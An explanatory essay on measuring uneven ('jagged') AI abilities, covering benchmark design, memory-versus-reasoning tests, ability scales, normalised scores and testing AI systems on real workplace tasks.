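The Wechsler test for adults allows a rougher estimate for people in general. Its index scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the difference between two indexes has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between them. Using the estimates of 0.48 and 0.72 for the correlation between working memory and intelligence, this comes to about 15 and 11 points, so a memory index 10 or 15 points above the reasoning index is common. Among the six multimodal models tested in 2024, the smallest gap was 64 points, more than four standard deviations. These models were clearly more uneven than nearly all people, even though part of the gap comes from giving them the digits as text. Newer models reason much better from pictures.

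According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one skill often predicts similar skills in people, whereas an AI system may answer a question perfectly and fail when someone rewords it. An employer can safely assume that a job applicant who can do advanced mathematics can also count, but the same assumption about a model might be wrong. The correlations across models show that strong models tend to do well on many benchmarks, but not that a model that answers one question correctly will always answer an easier one correctly.

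In rare cases, a brain injury leaves people unable to form lasting memories but still able to reason, converse and do arithmetic. Under the minimum rule they would score zero, yet few would say they had lost their general intelligence. Even a healthy adult might not meet the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that 100% represents mastery of all the tested abilities, not merely a college education.

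The best defense of the strict rules is that the injury does deprive these people of something central. They rely on skills they learned before it, and they would struggle to take up a new profession without constant help. The example therefore separates being able to solve a wide range of problems now from being able to keep acquiring abilities, though the two usually go together in people. A model without long-term storage can have a great deal of the first and very little of the second.

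### Does a strength make up for a weakness or hide it?

A mean lets strengths offset weaknesses, but whether they do in practice depends on the work. Suppose a job has four stages, and a system succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 75%. If every stage has to succeed and failures are independent, it finishes the job only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 22% of the time, so a strict rule suits this case. If the four stages are instead separate jobs and the user can give the fourth to someone else, the weakness matters very little, and a rule that allows trade-offs is a better fit.

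In OmniPlay, Gemini scored a superhuman 399.2 in one game but still failed most rule-discovery rounds in another unless it had a written list of colours and notes. The ability behind the high score was evidently not the one the other game required. A mean of 124 lets the high score offset the weak one, even though Gemini's strength in the first game did not make up for its weakness in the second.

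Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the use of strengths to cover for weaknesses. For example, a system may rely on very long inputs in place of lasting memory, or on search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Searching can correct invented facts, but it does not give the system a record of its own experience with a particular user or project. They argue that these workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability" and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

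However, people often work around their weaknesses by writing shopping lists, using calculators or drawing diagrams, and we usually count this as intelligent behaviour. Astra did something similar in a version of the ARC-AGI-3 test that let it run code. For a maze-like game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. It used its skill at programming to do work that it would otherwise have had to do move by move. ARC Prize counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code or notepad.

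The useful distinction is between workarounds that keep working when the task changes and those that don't. A long input works well as a substitute for lasting memory during an afternoon's work. A test could check whether this still works over weeks by making the history longer while keeping the questions the same. If performance holds up, the strength has made up for the weakness on that task, whereas a collapse would show that the earlier score hid the weakness.

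### Is human level the right mark?

The case for measuring AI against people is that the concept of intelligence comes from people. Without the comparison, it is hard to say which abilities a general system should have, or how much of each. Much of the public interest in AGI is also about whether AI could do what people do, which a human baseline measures directly.

Chen and colleagues counter that an octopus can control eight arms independently, which no person can do, yet nobody counts this against human intelligence. It may be equally arbitrary to mark down an AI system for lacking something that evolution happened to give people. The strongest reply is that some human abilities are not arbitrary, because any system meant to handle new situations over a long period needs some way to keep what it learns, whatever its body or origin. Reaction time and musical judgement are not necessary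 in this way, but they also count towards the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

Scoring a model against human players also changes the shape of its profile. Gemini earned 79% of the available points on the hard memory level and 83% on the medium strategy level, so by that measure it was about equally good at both. On OmniPlay's human scale, the same performances become 399 and 74, because people found the memory game very hard and the strategy game easy. Much of the gap between these two scores therefore comes from how the human players performed.

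The share of available points is no more neutral, since it depends on how hard the designers made each game. A third option is to base the standard on what a task requires. A system that transcribes emergency calls needs a certain accuracy, whether or not a person could match it. This standard shows clearly whether an uneven system is good enough for each use, but it doesn't produce an overall level of intelligence.

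## Choosing benchmark tasks for systems with uneven abilities

The choice of tasks in a benchmark partly determines which abilities look strong. Memory tests with long lists favour models, because people's scores fall as a list grows, while a model can often still look back at it. In OmniPlay's memory game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's normalised score rose from 114 to 399 as the sequences grew from 6 icons to 15.

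Choosing tasks because models fail at them biases a benchmark in favour of people. Suppose a model and a group of people both solve 80% of 1,000 puzzles, and the puzzles the model fails are no harder than average for people. If a designer keeps only the 200 puzzles the model failed, the model scores 0% on the new benchmark and people score about 80%. A second model of the same ability, whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, would also score about 80%, which could look like sudden progress.

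The mix of easy and hard questions also affects a model's score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the language model Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of 3,785 questions that draw mainly on knowledge of natural science. They note that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40%. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about this research, a single model can score above 90% on undemanding "reasoning" tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model can reason because one used harder questions.

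### What a task's label leaves out

The ability a benchmark is named for may not be the one that limits performance on it. Zhou and colleagues check benchmarks for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability it is meant to test, and it lacks specificity if it also makes heavy demands on other abilities. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable competence in several other areas.

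The ADeLe Team, which developed these scales, checked the construct validity of 14 benchmarks. Nine scored 0%, including one called "Reasoning", and the best, the science benchmark SciBench, scored 40%. The percentages fit a strict rule: the number of abilities a benchmark is both claimed and found to measure, divided by the number it is either claimed or found to measure. For SciBench, that is two out of five. The "Reasoning" benchmark could score 0% even if its questions require plenty of reasoning, because they may vary too little in how much they require.

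Designers can reduce a benchmark's demand for something they don't want to test, such as specialist knowledge. *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,168 picture puzzles that need little of it. The researchers had GPT-4o list the facts needed for 50 of the puzzles and for 50 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. The MMMU questions needed an average of 3.9 facts each, and the puzzles needed 1.1. Across open models, the correlation between knowing the relevant facts and answering correctly was 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on the puzzles.

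A single benchmark can combine abilities with very different scores. All the models that Song and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below the 5th percentile of 70 human volunteers overall. But OpenAI's o4-mini solved 68.7% of the analogy puzzles, slightly more than the median person's 66%. On the spatial puzzles it scored 45.5%, compared with 90% for the median person. A designer who had kept only one of these two puzzle types would have reported either human-level visual reasoning or a severe deficit, depending on the type.

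A task can also become harder without requiring more of the ability it is supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A student who gets each sum right 98% of the time would get all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but would get all the answers right in a 50-sum exercise only 36% of the time. The longer exercise tests consistency more than arithmetic. Long sequences in memory games and long plans in strategy games raise the same problem.

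### Varying memory and reasoning separately

A better test of the split between memory and reasoning would independently vary how much of each a single game requires. Giving a model the hidden information, as RNG-Bench does, removes much of the need for memory but doesn't change how much reasoning the game requires.

Imagine a game in which the player sees a row of cards, one at a time, each with a different symbol. All the cards then turn face down. The game points to one card and displays a list of rules, such as "a star leads to the blue room" and "the key to the blue room is in locker 31". The player has to work out which of 50 lockers to open. The researchers can vary two things:

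- **Items to retain:** the row has 5 or 20 cards.
- **Inference steps:** getting from the symbol to the locker takes one rule or four.

The rules stay on the screen, so a longer chain of reasoning doesn't require the player to remember more cards. The number of rules is the same every time, so the amount to read doesn't change. The same people and models play all four versions. These invented success rates show three possible patterns.

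| What limits the player | 5 cards, 1 rule | 20 cards, 1 rule | 5 cards, 4 rules | 20 cards, 4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Reasoning | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The combination | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the first row, only the number of cards matters, and in the second, only the number of rules. The player in the third row copes fairly well with either demand alone but not with both. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they can measure it by comparing the cost of the extra cards at each level of reasoning:

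- **With one rule:** 90 − 80 = 10 points
- **With four rules:** 80 − 20 = 60 points
- **Interaction:** 60 − 10 = 50 points

The interaction is zero in the other two rows. A large interaction would suggest that remembering and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, as they seem to in people. If they failed independently, the third player's score in the hardest version would be about 90 × (80/90) × (80/90) ≈ 71%, far above 20%.

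The calculation is less clear when each demand has a large effect of its own. Suppose a player scored 50% with 20 cards and one rule, and also with 5 cards and four rules. Subtracting both losses from 90% would predict 10% in the hardest version, while applying both as proportional losses would predict 28%. A score of 28% would then look like an interaction by the first method but not by the second, so researchers should choose a method in advance. They also need enough rounds. With 100 rounds per version, the standard error of the interaction in the third row is about 7.5 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 50 points but not one of 10.

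A model with superhuman memory and weak reasoning would show the second pattern and outscore people when there are 20 cards and one rule. But this game could not reveal below-random reasoning, because a guesser finds the right locker only 2% of the time. To test for it, researchers could offer four lockers, with a tempting mistake leading to one of the wrong ones. A model that always made the mistake would then score 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

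The game tests only deduction from stated rules. A second version could have the player infer the rules from examples on the screen, which would be closer to OmniPlay's rule-discovery game.

### Making the comparison fair

People and models need the same access to notes and replays. If the cards in a memory game remain in a model's input, only people have to remember them. But if the cards are deleted, a model with nowhere else to keep information would have to guess. Researchers could run the game twice, first letting every player look at any card again, then forbidding this but giving every player a notepad that holds ten words. The difference between a player's two scores would show how much that player depends on being able to look back.

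Invalid answers should have their own column in the results. Suppose that in 100 rounds a model opens the right locker 40 times, opens a wrong one 30 times and gives an unreadable answer 30 times. Its success rate is 40%, but it was right in 57% of the rounds where it gave a readable answer. The first figure reflects what a user would experience, and the second is closer to a measure of reasoning. If only the second were published, a model could score higher by giving invalid answers to the hard questions.

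Scores near 0% or 100% can hide differences in difficulty. With one rule, a model might score 100% whether there are 5 cards or 20, while with four rules, the same increase in cards lowers its score from 80% to 40%. The apparent 40-point interaction between rules and cards may arise because the one-rule versions were too easy to show any effect of the extra cards. A single pair of levels will rarely suit both people and the strongest models. A full study would need a range of levels for each demand, from very easy to nearly impossible, and could compare the levels at which each player's success rate falls to 50%.

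Normalised scores can reverse a pattern, so the raw scores should appear beside them. Suppose people's success rate falls from 90% with 5 cards to 30% with 20, while a model's falls from 90% to 80%. With random play at 2%, the model's scores on OmniPlay's scale are:

- **5 cards:** 100 × (90 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 100
- **20 cards:** 100 × (80 − 2) / (30 − 2) ≈ 279

The model did worse with more cards, but its normalised score nearly tripled. Both results are useful, and readers need the raw scores to see the drop in performance.

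A profile describes one model with one harness and can go out of date within months, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026. Researchers should retest new models on freshly generated rounds, which the models can't have seen in training. Running a few older models on the same rounds would show whether the new set is harder or easier than the last.

### Estimating abilities from what tasks demand

Building a new game for every pair of abilities would take a lot of work. Some researchers instead label the questions in existing benchmarks by the abilities they require, and infer a model's abilities from which questions it gets right.

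Any such inference depends on assumptions about how abilities produce answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state these assumptions as an explicit theory of capability. To show why, they analysed the results of seven small open models on eight language tasks under four theories. One theory equates ability with average accuracy. Another, item response theory, gives more credit for success on harder questions, so a model that was equally accurate on two tasks had a lower ability score on the one with easier questions.

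The other two theories break each task down into skills. The simpler one included social reasoning among the skills needed to recommend films, so failures on that task lowered the models' social reasoning scores. The fourth theory added world knowledge as a skill, so some of those failures could be attributed to a lack of it instead. The models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, although their answers had not changed. Evaluators of OmniPlay's strategy game must likewise choose whether to attribute failures to poor planning or poor vision.

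Jo and Wilson recommend publishing an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks are thought to require, which conditions varied and whether other plausible theories would change the conclusion. They did not test whether any of the four theories predicts performance on new tasks.

#### General scales

Zhou and colleagues did test prediction. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and five kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people, with an average correlation of 0.86.

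A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for natural science, so it would answer about half of the questions at that level correctly. This score should hardly change when someone adds more hard questions, unlike average accuracy, and it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

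The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models to estimate how likely the model was to answer a given question correctly. Each predictor used the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The table compares these predictors with two others that used the text of the questions.

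| Predictor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on new ones. This is good evidence that knowing what a question demands helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly. It is less direct evidence for ability profiles, because the predictor learned from each model's past successes and failures instead of comparing the model's profile with the question's demands.

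Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the percentage of correct predictions. Its AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

Predictions were worse for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few very hard questions, and o1 answered 84% of the whole collection correctly. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably fail even fewer questions, which would leave less data for predicting their failures.

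The method also can't settle the question of memory and reasoning in multimodal models, because it covers only text and none of its 18 scales measures working memory. The researchers consider working memory not very informative about AI systems.

#### Profiles for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) did include memory. The study started with 18 abilities, including working memory, episodic memory (remembering past events) and semantic memory (remembering facts). Two language models rated 19,535 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required. The researchers dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed too much. They then merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others.

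Working memory ended up in the same group as pattern recognition, mental flexibility and thinking about one's own thinking. These abilities differ, but existing benchmarks rarely test one without the others. This is a strong reason to use games that vary each demand separately, because relabelling cannot separate abilities that always occur together.

Prunty and colleagues estimated ability profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI and found them broadly similar. Semantic memory was usually the strongest ability, with an average estimate of 5.59, while reasoning about how objects and actions cause results was among the weakest, at 1.22. This looks like another split between memory and reasoning.

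The raw scores show almost no such gap. The models correctly answered 59.0% of the questions requiring semantic memory and 56.8% of those requiring this kind of reasoning. Nearly every question requires both abilities, so the difference between the estimates depends on the demand ratings and on the statistical model used to attribute each failure to particular abilities. Prunty and colleagues also say that the same level on two scales may not be equally demanding. A profile of this kind is therefore safer for comparing two models' memory than for comparing one model's memory with its reasoning.

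The statistical model also has to specify how much strong abilities make up for weak ones. Prunty and colleagues chose a setting between the plain mean and the minimum because it worked well on 20 simulated models with known ability profiles. The estimated profile shapes correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it shows only that the method works if those assumptions are right.

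To find out what jobs require, the researchers asked 410 employees to choose five important work activities. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five abilities they considered most essential. The researchers then rated each AI system by averaging its ability scores, weighted by these points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, so the detailed profiles led to the same choice as a simple overall ranking. An employer also can't tell from the scores whether the best system is good enough, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. The researchers compare this to an athlete who can jump two metres and will fail at three, which you can predict only if you know the height of the bar. They did not check their scores against performance on real work, and they recommend using the scores to choose systems for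 a trial.

### Testing on the work itself

An employer with one well-defined job could skip the profile and try the system on a sample of real cases. Jo and Wilson discuss this alternative, which prioritizes predicting real outcomes such as failures and user satisfaction. They agree that performance in use is the final test, but argue that a theory of capability helps explain what a test result predicts.

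Unlike a profile, direct testing doesn't require anyone to decide which abilities the job needs or to assume how they combine. It also includes the documents, software and unusual requests that benchmarks leave out. For a hospital that wants to transcribe consultations, 200 of its own recordings are probably better evidence than any score for auditory memory.

Public benchmarks may have a different mix of tasks from the one users bring. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) starts with 1,173 tasks from 253 papers on multimodal benchmarks, excludes some, including those without images, and compares the rest with real sessions. For each pair of abilities, it divides the pair's share of benchmark tasks by its share of sessions. If reading a chart and doing arithmetic occurred together in 10% of sessions but only 2% of benchmark tasks, the ratio would be 0.2. A model could then have a high average score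 despite being poor at a combination people often need.

A direct test also has limits. If a system handles 180 of 200 cases correctly, its true success rate is probably between about 86% and 94%. If it handles all 200 correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which may be too high for medical records. The result is also weak evidence of how the system will do on the next job, and the employer has to repeat the test when the model changes. Prunty and colleagues add that a system in use will almost certainly face combinations of demands that nobody tested.

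Knowing where a system fails can be as useful as raising its average performance. Gans compares a model to a bridge with short, safe spans and long, dangerous ones. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Someone who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the rest, even if crossing blindly would be too risky. Gans also shows that learning where a model is reliable by trial and error can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

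A profile could speed up that search by suggesting where to look. If a model's accuracy in a controlled game fell sharply only when it had to combine many facts over several steps, the hospital could include more long consultations with complicated histories in its 200 recordings. The hospital would then have to weight the results by how often such consultations occur to estimate the overall failure rate.
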